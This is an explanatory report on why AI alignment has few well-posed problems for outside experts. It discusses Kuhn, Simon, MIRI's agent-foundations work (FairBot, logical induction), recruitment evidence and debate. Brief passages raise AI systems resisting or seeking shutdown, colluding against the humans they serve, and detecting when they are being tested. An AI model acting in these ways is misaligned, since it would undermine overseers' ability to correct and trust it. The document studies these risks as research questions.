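# The shortage of well-posed alignment problems for experts from other fields

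## What a well-posed problem is and why alignment has few of them

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Developers shape a modern system's aims through training rather than programming them in directly. They train a large neural network on text and then adjust it, largely by rewarding the responses that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The resulting system usually does what the raters wanted in situations that resemble its training. Alignment researchers study why it sometimes does something else, how to notice this before it causes harm, and whether the same methods will work on systems more capable than the raters.

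Scalable oversight is the part of alignment that deals with this last worry. It covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. A rater who can tell whether a short summary of a news article is accurate probably cannot tell whether a program of ten thousand lines contains a hidden flaw. If the reward depends on the rater's verdict, training will favour programs that merely look right. The forum post *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that human feedback worked well on the models of the day but will probably fail on superhuman ones, because people cannot reliably supervise them. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. The hope is that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer alone.

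Mathematics, physics, economics, psychology and philosophy all seem relevant to questions like these. In this report, an outside expert is an established researcher in a field other than machine learning who has not worked on alignment before. Outside experts who want to help can find nothing definite to work on, because alignment has few well-posed problems.

### Four conditions

A problem is well-posed when its statement is precise enough that a competent outsider can start on it and a neutral judge could tell whether someone has solved it. (Mathematicians also use the phrase in a narrower sense, for equations with exactly one solution that varies continuously with the data.) An outside expert who wants to make AI safer needs somewhat more than this. A suitable problem meets four conditions:

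- Clear statement: the expert can tell what the task is without first spending a year in the field.
- Agreed test of success: people who disagree about much else would accept the same result as a solution.
- Fit with the expert's methods: the problem calls for something that this person does well, such as proving theorems or designing experiments on human judgment.
- Link to safety: there is an explicit argument, with its assumptions, that runs from a solution of the problem to a lower risk from AI.

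A problem can be clearly important but too vague to work on. Suppose an AI company asks some visiting academics to "make the system honest". This matters because developers who can trust a system's reports about its own work will catch many other faults early. But the academics can't start until someone defines "honest". It might mean saying only true things, saying only what one believes, or leaving no false impression, and a system could do one of these without the others.

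A philosopher among the visitors picks one meaning, that the system should never assert what it believes to be false. The problem is now better stated, and its link to safety is as strong as before. But researchers still can't test whether a system meets this standard, because they have no agreed way to tell what a neural network believes, or even agreed criteria for saying that it believes anything.

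A statistician therefore drops the word "believes" and redefines the task as training the system until it matches the answer key on 99 per cent of 10,000 factual questions. A machine learning group could start immediately, and anyone could mark the result. But the test measures knowledge more than honesty. A system could pass by answering every question correctly and still lie about the one matter its developers could not check.

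A mathematician goes further and models the system's belief as a string of *n* random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The system announces whether the number of ones is even or odd, and an inspector may read some of the bits before deciding whether to accept the announcement. The problem is to find how many bits the inspector must read to do better than guess, and the answer is all *n*. If even one bit remains unread, it is equally likely to make the count even or odd, so the other bits carry no information about whether the announcement is true. This is a theorem with a two-line proof. To connect it with AI, however, someone would have to argue that a network stores its beliefs as independent bits and that the truth of its statements depends on all of them at once, and there is no good reason to think either.

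| Version of the task | Clear statement | Agreed test | Fit with methods | Link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system honest | No | No | Nobody's in particular | Strong |
| Never assert what it believes false | Partly | No | Philosophy, in part | Strong |
| Match an answer key | Yes | Yes | Statistics, machine learning | Weak |
| Bits and inspector | Yes | Yes, a proof | Mathematics | Missing |

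The mathematics is sound, but at each step someone replaced a concept that nobody could measure with something measurable, and nobody defended the replacement. Critics of such work call this the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his lost keys under the lamp because that is where the light is.

### Puzzles and ill-structured problems

*The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, gives the classic account of where clear problems come from. Researchers in a mature science share a paradigm, a body of accepted achievements from which they learn what good questions and answers look like. They spend most of their time solving puzzles, which Kuhn defines as problems that the community can assume have a solution and for which rules limit what counts as one. A jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes may have no solution,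 so failing to complete it doesn't show that the solver is poor. A child who arranges the pieces of a proper jigsaw into a pretty pattern has made a picture, but the rules don't count it as a solution.

A problem's rules matter even when they are inconvenient. For much of the eighteenth century, nobody could derive the moon's observed motion from Newton's laws, and some scientists suggested changing the law of gravitation at small distances. Kuhn regards that as replacing the puzzle with a different one. The original puzzle remained unsolved until 1750, when someone worked out how to apply the existing laws.

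Kuhn also says that a good puzzle need not be important. He gives a cure for cancer and the design of a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that are often not puzzles, and adds that a paradigm can insulate scientists from socially important problems that its concepts and instruments cannot express. A clear statement, an agreed test and a fit with methods therefore describe an ordinary puzzle in a mature science, but a well-posed alignment problem also needs a link to safety. A physicist who builds a better spectrometer can rely on other physicists to know why spectrometers matter. Alignment researchers can rely less on their field for this because it is pre-paradigmatic, meaning its members do not yet agree on its basic concepts, methods and standard problems. Careful work in such a field can go to waste. Kuhn mentions the eighteenth-century experimenters who measured electrical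 attraction with pan balances and got results that were neither simple nor consistent. Nobody could use these results to advance the theory of electricity, and people could see what they showed only in retrospect, once there was a later paradigm.

Herbert Simon's *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) takes the problem solver's point of view and lists six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem. There must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The solver must be able to represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between; the possible moves; and whatever it learns along the way. If the problem concerns the outside world, the representation must reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation. Psychologists still use the distinction.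 Reed's *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (2016) treats well-structured problems as puzzles with well-defined initial and goal states.

Simon then argued that hardly any problem meets every criterion on the list. Even proving a theorem in formal logic fails if the solver may use an analogy or a model that nobody specified beforehand. In chess, a best move exists in principle, but a program cannot search far enough to find it, so the programmer supplies an approximate score for positions and the program maximises that. Maximising the score is a well-structured problem, but a program can solve it perfectly and still lose the game, which is the same kind of failure as in the honesty example above.

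Simon concluded that the problems people meet in the world are ill-structured, and that they acquire structure only as somebody prepares them for a solver. An architect begins a house with no definite test for a solution and no complete list of possible designs, then divides the job into a floor plan, a roof and a heating system, each of which soon becomes a routine technical task. Simon quotes an old account of how the British Admiralty designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set general requirements for speed, armour and guns, and some fourteen departments of specialists then settled the details. Each department had a fairly well-structured job, though the problem as a whole remained ill-structured. He also warned that people working on separate parts tend to neglect how the parts interact, and that the finished design can violate a requirement it met at an earlier stage.

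This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to divide alignment into problems for outside experts, and Simon himself saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds of problem. But the architect relies on memory and on handbooks of existing houses, and the Admiralty relied on earlier ships. Alignment researchers have no such examples to show them how to divide the problem, because nobody has built an AI system that is far more capable than its overseers and that everyone has good reason to call safe.

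Mathematicians know this preparatory stage from their own work. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which presents ten research questions as a test for AI systems, notes that such questions belong to the last and best-specified stage of research. It says that most of the important parts of research involve "figuring out what the question actually is" and developing a framework in which someone can answer it. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture depended on Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and on the new kind of dynamics Hamilton had invented for them. A mathematician who asks for a crisp alignment problem may be willing to do the earlier work, but an outside expert lacks the long familiarity with the subject that it requires.

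### Why alignment is short of puzzles

Much of what alignment researchers want to know concerns systems that do not exist yet and would be better than people at nearly everything. Researchers experiment on current models, but the results apply to those future systems only if the behaviour carries over. Two competent people can accept the same result and still disagree about whether it counts as progress, so the field has no agreed test of success.

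Feedback is poor for a related reason. Engineers normally build a thing, watch it fail and repair it. In June 2026, Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote in the forum post *PSA* that few people work directly on aligning superintelligent systems, and took no position on whether this was good or bad. One reader replied that theory without experiment has a bad record, but that experimenting on a superintelligent system requires building one first, and a failure could kill everyone. Other readers thought this too gloomy. One argued that new sciences have usually grown by trial and error, guided by only a narrow understanding, and that alignment can do the same by asking modest questions, such as whether a model's written reasoning reveals that it is starting to misbehave. If they are right, the field needs fewer precise theoretical problems than an outsider might suppose.

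The same readers argued over historical precedents, including the first nuclear reactors. Physicists could not calculate from first principles whether a given reactor would sustain a chain reaction. But according to one participant, they knew well before any reactor went critical that they needed to measure the reproduction factor, and that the reaction would grow exponentially if this factor exceeded 1.0. A chemist or an engineer could help with that without sharing the physicists' whole outlook. Alignment researchers have not agreed on a comparable quantity.

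Alignment researchers also disagree about what is worth doing. A research agenda says which problems matter for alignment, in what order, and why, and existing agendas rank problems very differently. Interpretability, for example, is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network in terms a person can understand. Its most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer networks completely. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from this goal. The team now tries to solve problems that lie directly on the path to safe advanced AI, measures its progress on proxy tasks (stand-ins that give a result on today's models), and has urged like-minded researchers to do the same. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's work on whether a Claude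 model can tell that it is being tested, in which simply steering the network's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

Leo Gao (2025) takes the opposite view of the same problem in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to understand fully how networks work, because this makes it much easier to distinguish between hypotheses that are otherwise hard to tell apart. Gao also sees plenty of progress in finding simple circuits, the small parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation.

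A mathematician who is good at taking complicated objects apart might propose to describe exactly how one small network computes its output. The problem is fairly clear and suits the mathematician's skills very well. On Gao's agenda, it is also relevant to safety. On the DeepMind team's agenda, the mathematician would probably do more good working on something else. Gao and the DeepMind team both know the technical facts, so a better introduction to the subject would not resolve their disagreement for the newcomer.

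People also disagree about what counts as alignment work. Nguyen and Barnett could name only a few groups that try directly to align superintelligent systems: the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals. One reader estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting many who study existing models. Another objected to the inclusion of DeepMind's work on debate, arguing that debate will not scale indefinitely and only generates rewards for training. Nguyen and Barnett conceded that their original title had been needlessly provocative and that they had no strong opinion about which work should count as direct.

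Some people close to the field doubt that much speculative work remains to do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he believed current strategies will be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer itself considers some of the biggest problems far from solved. An outside expert who asked all of these people which problems to work on would get several incompatible answers, including that few are left.

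### What newcomers report

There is direct evidence that newcomers run into the shortage, though none of it is strong and most is from 2022. Mathematicians were still asking what to work on in 2026. The largest source of evidence is *Quantitative analysis of interviews*, which covers 97 conversations with machine learning researchers in February and March 2022. Of the 55 who answered a question about whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of those 13 said they would need to learn more about the problem, or would need a more specific research question or incentives to work on it. Those who were not interested gave other reasons, such as having different priorities and skills or wanting to see examples of the risk in current systems.

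This is consistent with a shortage but doesn't establish one. The summary figure combines people who lacked knowledge, people who lacked a research question and people who lacked a reason to switch. The interviewer tended to skip this interview question with sceptics, and one person did most of the tagging without a systematic check. The interviewees were also machine learning researchers, whose skills ought to fit alignment problems more easily than an economist's or a topologist's.

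One example is a mathematics graduate student who asked on a forum, in or before May 2022, *What are the coolest topics in AI safety*. The student thought safety research was valuable, but had taken a semester of machine learning and read about five safety papers without finding any of it appealing. The complaint was partly about elegance, and the student said that importance alone was not motivating. The student also liked asking whether an algorithm of a given speed exists for a given mathematical problem, but did not want to look for ways to turn real-world problems into mathematical ones, which AI safety seemed to involve a lot of.

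One person who replied to the student said that for most open problems in the field, nobody yet knows how to state them crisply enough for mathematics to resolve them. Another suggested learning a mature neighbouring subject, such as learning theory or the mathematics of causation, since AI safety had no accepted formalism of its own. A third described open questions about debate and its relation to complexity theory, but warned that they were not of the "solve a fully formalized problem" sort. A category theorist at master's level had also failed to connect their mathematics with alignment. When a researcher listed several mathematical theories built with alignment in mind, the student called them "a lot of solid 'maybe's" after a run of noes, and later judged that following some of that work would first require learning more mathematics. This evidence comes from one student, who is not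 an established expert, and a handful of self-selected replies. Still, a willing, trained person failed to find a problem, and people inside the field agreed that there were few to offer.

Weaker evidence comes from a discussion connected with *Why don't you introduce really impressive people you personally know*, a forum post about recruiting for alignment. Someone there guessed that to catch a complexity theorist's attention, a question would have to sound like "the separation of complexity classes between aligned and unaligned AI", but make more sense. The writer could imitate the form of a well-posed problem but had no real example. The forum post *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* offers some evidence that money was not the main obstacle. Academics were less concerned about funding than people in industry were, and only 2 of 61 participants in an introductory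 safety course planned to seek any. In conversation, researchers preferred explanation to persuasion and found it helpful when people shared existing papers.

### Two diagnoses

One explanation for the shortage is that good problems exist but have been poorly explained. On this view, they are scattered through forum posts or known only to a few researchers, and are described in a vocabulary that other disciplines have not learnt. In support of this, only 41 per cent of the researchers in *Quantitative analysis of interviews* had heard of AI alignment, and a single well-informed reply moved the graduate student from no to maybe. The remedy would be better lists, textbooks and mentors. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI safety* welcomed the idea of a field with well-defined and widely accepted research problems that journals and grant-makers could recognise.

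The rival diagnosis is that the problems that matter cannot yet be stated. The disputes between research agendas support this, since they divide people who already understand the field, and so does the reply that nobody knows how to make most of the open problems precise. If this is right, the field would need people prepared to spend years on definitions, and ready-made problems for experts from other fields would have to wait. One person who answered the graduate student expected the balance to shift from theory builders towards problem solvers over time, and advised checking back occasionally.

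Both diagnoses could be right about different parts of the field, but they lead to different expectations when somebody publishes a list of problems, offers a prize or hires an eminent outsider. If explanation is the obstacle, we should see outside experts solve some of the problems and alignment researchers use the results. If the important problems cannot yet be stated, some of the listed problems will stay too vague to start on. Others will become precise by losing their connection to safety, and solving them will advance the experts' own disciplines without reducing the risk from AI.

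## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's problems for mathematicians

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was early to write alignment problems for people outside the field. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and for years it had spent most of its effort on public outreach. Its staff called alignment "Friendly AI". Luke Muehlhauser, who became its executive director, noticed that people newly convinced that the subject was important often asked about the technical research agenda, little of which the institute had written down. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"* (2012), Muehlhauser suggested a document that would define the open problems as formally as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder and main researcher, would spend a month describing them on a forum, and a team of about ten would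 rewrite the descriptions in academic form. Muehlhauser estimated that the project would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000.

An earlier forum post, *Open Problems*, took as its models the 23 problems David Hilbert set for mathematicians around 1900 and the million-dollar prizes of the Clay Mathematics Institute. But Hilbert's readers already shared most of the concepts they needed. Muehlhauser's sample list included "formalizations of value extrapolation", meaning a mathematical account of what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. MIRI's staff admitted that most of their problems were still philosophy, but they looked for mathematicians because they expected the main work to be turning the philosophy into mathematics and then solving it. Muehlhauser also wanted to keep much of the agenda secret, for the same reason one might hide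 the DNA sequence of a synthetic virus.

In 2013 MIRI made technical research its main activity and held five workshops. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky explained that the plan was to bring together people who could map out all the theoretical problems ahead, and to find funding for them.

### The technical agenda

MIRI released a full agenda and six supporting papers in December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). It later renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations", which is now the usual name for the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and beliefs are.

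Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, begin with the limits of testing. They describe an evolutionary algorithm used to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A system more intelligent than its developers would find stranger solutions, and some might be catastrophic. Developers therefore need to understand exactly what problem a system is solving and why it can be expected to solve it. Theorists could start on the first question immediately, but the second has to wait until such systems exist.

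Soares and Fallenstein compare this with computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can finish that search, but Shannon's description gave programmers a clear idea of what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. The analogy makes MIRI's position look somewhat better than it is, since Shannon started with a game whose rules and winning positions everyone accepted.

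The agenda has six topics: how an agent can model a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about logical facts it has not yet worked out, how it can trust a more intelligent successor, how to make it accept correction, and how it can learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately but that few were working on. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active community. They also wanted problems whose solutions would help with aligned systems in particular, and that people could not safely hand over to an AI.

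Many of the boxed "technical problems" in the agenda are still not well-posed. One is to find "a satisfactory set of priors over logical sentences", that is, starting probabilities for mathematical statements. Soares and Fallenstein say that researchers did not yet know which properties such probabilities should have, or which were possible. A logician could recognize this as a logic problem and follow the argument for its importance, but would not know when it was solved. The "shutdown problem" is clearer. The task is to design preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving the agent a reason to press the button or to stop others from pressing it.

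The decision theory problems concern what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Suppose a program plays a game against an exact copy of itself. The copy will make the same move as the program, although neither can influence the other. Standard causal reasoning ignores this match and treats the copy's move as fixed. Another question is how the program should reason about an opponent that runs the same algorithm written in a different programming language. MIRI's first workshop of 2013 produced a precise answer to one version of this question.

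### FairBot and Löb's theorem

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets none. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before they move, and that they play only once. Since the 1980s, theorists have known of a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies will cooperate, but if somebody adds a comment to one of them, both will defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, the simulations will never end.

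*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. If there is such a proof, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program does and about what PA itself can prove. For any sentence φ, the sentence □φ means "there is a proof of φ in PA".

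Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, resolves this:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

According to the theorem, PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ is provable, then φ is true") only for sentences φ that it can also prove. This is surprising because the condition looks weak, and one might expect PA to prove it for every sentence.

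The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed by Gödel's methods, that PA can prove equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Suppose that PA also proves □φ → φ, and reason inside PA. Assume that ψ is provable. Then "if ψ is provable, then φ" is provable too, because it is equivalent to ψ. It is also provable that ψ is provable, since PA can check proofs. Hence φ is provable, and φ follows by □φ → φ. PA therefore proves "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. PA can then also prove that ψ is provable, and φ follows.

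Take two FairBots, perhaps written in different programming languages. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of B, so □B → A. Likewise, □A → B. PA can prove both statements from the programs' code.
2. It follows that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains everything needed for a proof of A and a proof of B. So □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
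4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in place of φ. So PA proves "A and B".
6. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

Two FairBots cooperate because each acts on finding a proof that the other cooperates, and defects only by default. Mutual defection might otherwise seem just as consistent, since both programs would defect if neither found a proof. By the same argument, two programs that each defected on finding a proof of the other's defection, and cooperated by default, would both defect.

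FairBot cooperates only when PA proves that the opponent will cooperate. As long as PA proves no falsehoods about programs, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could safely defect and get 3 points. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This second proof uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, exploits the unconditional cooperator, and remains unexploitable. No program is best against every opponent, however, since for any program someone could write an opponent that defects against only that one.

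This is very satisfactory as mathematics, because the question is clear and a logician with no interest in AI could check the answer. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who did not work for MIRI, had found the first proof that two FairBots cooperate. Researchers have since formalised this kind of game theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field.

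The link to safety is much less complete. Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Their programs exchange source code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the argument to programs with a limited search, though how long the search must be remains an open problem. Someone would also have to show that the theorem applies to trained neural networks, whose code is short but whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights. It is far harder to prove anything about those weights.

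Even then, cooperation between AI systems might not be good for people. Levine points out that systems transparent to each other could collude against the humans they are supposed to serve, in ways those humans could neither match nor detect. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to use the result less directly, as a contribution to a general theory of good decisions, because a system with good goals could still do harm if its decision procedure were faulty. This also assumes that developers will be able to choose, or at least check, an advanced system's decision procedure.

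### Logical induction

FairBot needs a proof before it will cooperate, but most reasoners have to act on mathematical beliefs that they cannot yet prove. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help them, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies that it is, including "1 + 1 = 2". A perfect probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

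The best-known later result of MIRI's programme, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), deals with this difficulty by treating a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a stock market. A share in each mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means that the reasoner gives the sentence a 50 per cent probability and will buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences.

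Traders look at each day's prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible winnings grow without limit. The possible losses and winnings are those that could occur under any assignment of true and false consistent with the list so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit it. A trader runs in polynomial time if the time it needs to work out day *n*'s trades grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

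This requirement has many consequences. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high and make unlimited profits. No trader can do this to a logical inductor, so every price must converge. Or suppose the market charged 15 cents for "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" for every large *n*. If the digits behave like random ones, about a tenth of these sentences are true, so a trader who sold a share in each would earn an average of about 5 cents per share. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict the digits.

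Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and gave an algorithm for one. Roughly, the algorithm works through an ever longer list of traders, limits what each can lose, and combines them into one large trader. Every day it finds prices at which this trader can gain almost nothing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same authors, lists twelve properties that researchers had wanted from a good reasoner about logic. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm so that a computer can run it and fast traders cannot exploit it, and the other ten properties turned out to follow from these two.

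They had written in their first paper that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution" to the problem of logical uncertainty. So they had to define a satisfactory solution as well as find one. Defining it is the preparatory work that Simon described, which an outsider usually cannot do. This work is also the best evidence in MIRI's favour, because it turned a vague problem in the 2014 agenda into a definition and a theorem within two years.

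Garrabrant and colleagues nevertheless call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, it makes no decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Before it could make an AI system safer, someone would need to find guarantees that hold within a realistic time and show that they apply to the reasoning of a trained network. MIRI did not expect real systems to be theorem provers. In a 2016 reply to reviewers for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with strong reservations about this research, a MIRI researcher wrote that the systems in question need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. Soares and Fallenstein had promised tools that would help with aligned systems in particular, but good reasoning is useful for any goal, so a practical logical inductor would help a system with harmful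 goals just as much.

### How many outsiders came

MIRI's *2013 in Review* gives the best figures. Thirty-five researchers took part in that year's workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. Only three of the 35 held faculty positions. John Baez, a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, came in December, but almost everyone was under 30 and had published little. In about half a year, MIRI received 227 serious applications for workshops. By the end of the year it had judged 60 applicants promising and still had 47 applications to process. Twenty-three of the 60 attended a workshop in 2013, and about half of those 23 had had little or no previous contact with MIRI.

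First-time workshop attendees gave a median rating of 8.5 out of 10 for how happy they were to have come, and MIRI expected to hire two of the year's participants. But Muehlhauser, who wrote the review, had hoped the workshops would lead to more independent work than they did. Leading researchers told him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that following it would take more effort than they were willing to make. Describing the work more clearly took a lot of researchers' time, about two months for a single paper on how a program can trust its own successors.

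Muehlhauser also observed that many of the problems could pass as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science, and he could find related academic work for every problem Yudkowsky had described. An outsider could therefore study them without caring about AI, but Muehlhauser thought that people who did so could work all day on something very close to the real problem and produce nothing of value for it. In his view, the most useful results came from people who kept the purpose in mind. If he is right, outsiders need both a clear problem statement and enough understanding of its link to safety to notice when their work drifts away from it.

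The only records for later years are lists of participants. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists six introductory workshops in 2015, each on one topic from the agenda. The lists show a few guests becoming staff. Scott Garrabrant came from the University of California, Los Angeles, in May 2015 and was at MIRI by September 2016, when *Logical Induction* appeared. Abram Demski, a guest from the University of Southern California in 2013, and Sam Eisenstat, who attended in 2015 while at Twitter, had both joined by April 2017. The workshops were thus a fairly good way to recruit young mathematicians, but there is much less evidence that established experts kept working on the problems after they left and solved them.

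### Why MIRI stopped

MIRI moved away from the agenda in stages. From 2017 it focused mainly on a different, more engineering-heavy line of research, which its leaders judged in 2020 to have largely failed. MIRI (2024) says it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to public awareness and governance in 2023. The Agent Foundations team continued until mid-2024, when MIRI closed it, as Abram Demski (2024) recounts in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

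The main reason was that MIRI's leaders had come to believe that AI more capable than people might be only years away, and that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before it arrived. After the release of ChatGPT, they also found politicians and the public more willing to listen than they had expected, so an international agreement to halt development seemed more promising. They thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, though they did not say that the problems in the agenda were the wrong ones.

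### Verdicts in 2026

In 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems, and many mathematicians wondered what to do next. The forum post *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* urged people in AI safety to reach these mathematicians before they went to work for AI companies. In the discussion, one participant recalled MIRI's attempt to divide alignment into pieces for mathematicians and asked which problems were still open and seemed to matter.

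One commenter replied that many of MIRI's problems are either ill-defined or too hard. Programs are so varied and complicated that most general questions about them are intractable, and MIRI's work had relied on proofs about programs from the start. Other problems are ill-defined because they concern things that do not exist. For instance, working out what would follow if a program gave a different answer from the one it actually gives requires reasoning about a logical impossibility. Even listing the properties that a good account of this should have requires philosophical progress. The commenter thought progress was possible, but only if somebody made the problems tractable while keeping them relevant to AI. A working mathematician who had occasionally tried to think about these questions agreed. These are only two opinions, but they fit what Soares and Fallenstein had admitted about logical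 priors in 2014.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, was more pessimistic. MIRI used to tell people that alignment was more a mathematical problem than a programming one. Benson-Tilsen now considers it more philosophical and conceptual than mathematical, and wrote of newcomers, "I don't think you can feasibly point people at the parts" that matter. In Benson-Tilsen's experience, people do not stay with large unresolved questions for years or keep their basic assumptions open to revision. Benson-Tilsen admitted to being unsure of the explanation, and possibly deluded. The forum post *Agent foundations*, by someone who works in the field, gives a related reason why many people don't "get" the subject. A mathematician can prove a theorem whether or not its axioms describe anything real, and a scientist can test a theory by its predictions, but agent foundations does not quite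 follow either model.

If Benson-Tilsen is right, better lists of problems will not help much. Garrabrant, Demski and Eisenstat all attended MIRI's workshops as guests and then spent years on its problems, which is some evidence against this view. That evidence is weaker if, as Benson-Tilsen believes, even three times the alignment research of the past two decades would not come close to a solution.

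All three are now on a new agent foundations team at Resolution, a research organisation that wants to use AI to speed up alignment research. Their colleague Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, argues that MIRI's tradition deserves to continue. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about situations they have never observed, but AI developers cannot. The team wants a theory for asking exact questions about what a highly capable system will do after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Its first projects concern the nature of concepts, trust between agents, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen also thinks researchers should be curious about these questions for their own sake, because researchers without that curiosity tend to avoid the deep confusions that somebody eventually has to resolve.

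Gillen shares MIRI's worry about time, and expects this research, like most work on AI safety, to be of little use if superintelligence arrives soon. Gillen gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence but, unlike MIRI, which closed its team, sees value in continuing to work on the theory in the meantime. Gillen plans to recruit more experienced researchers first and junior ones later.

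## Question lists for psychologists and philosophers

MIRI wrote its problems for mathematicians. In 2019, three lists appeared for experts outside mathematics and machine learning. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, wrote one for social scientists. Richard Ngo collected 30 questions for people with expertise outside AI, and Wei Dai listed problems for philosophers. Irving and Askell also proposed an experiment, and researchers have run versions of it since.

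### Debate and its judge

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the idea that AI systems could learn what people value from their answers to a very large number of questions. The trouble is that people often answer badly, because of prejudice, ignorance or lack of time. Debate is a way to get better answers from the same people:

1. Someone asks a question, and two AI systems give different answers.
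2. The systems take turns to defend their own answer and attack the other one. They may also warn the judge about a bias or a misleading point.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. One system's win is the other's loss. Developers train both systems on the results, much as they train systems to play Go.

Suppose two systems debate where a traveller should go on holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer and loses. The judge has read only one of a huge number of possible exchanges, but a skilled debater would have raised a better objection if one existed, so the result is some evidence about the exchanges that did not take place.

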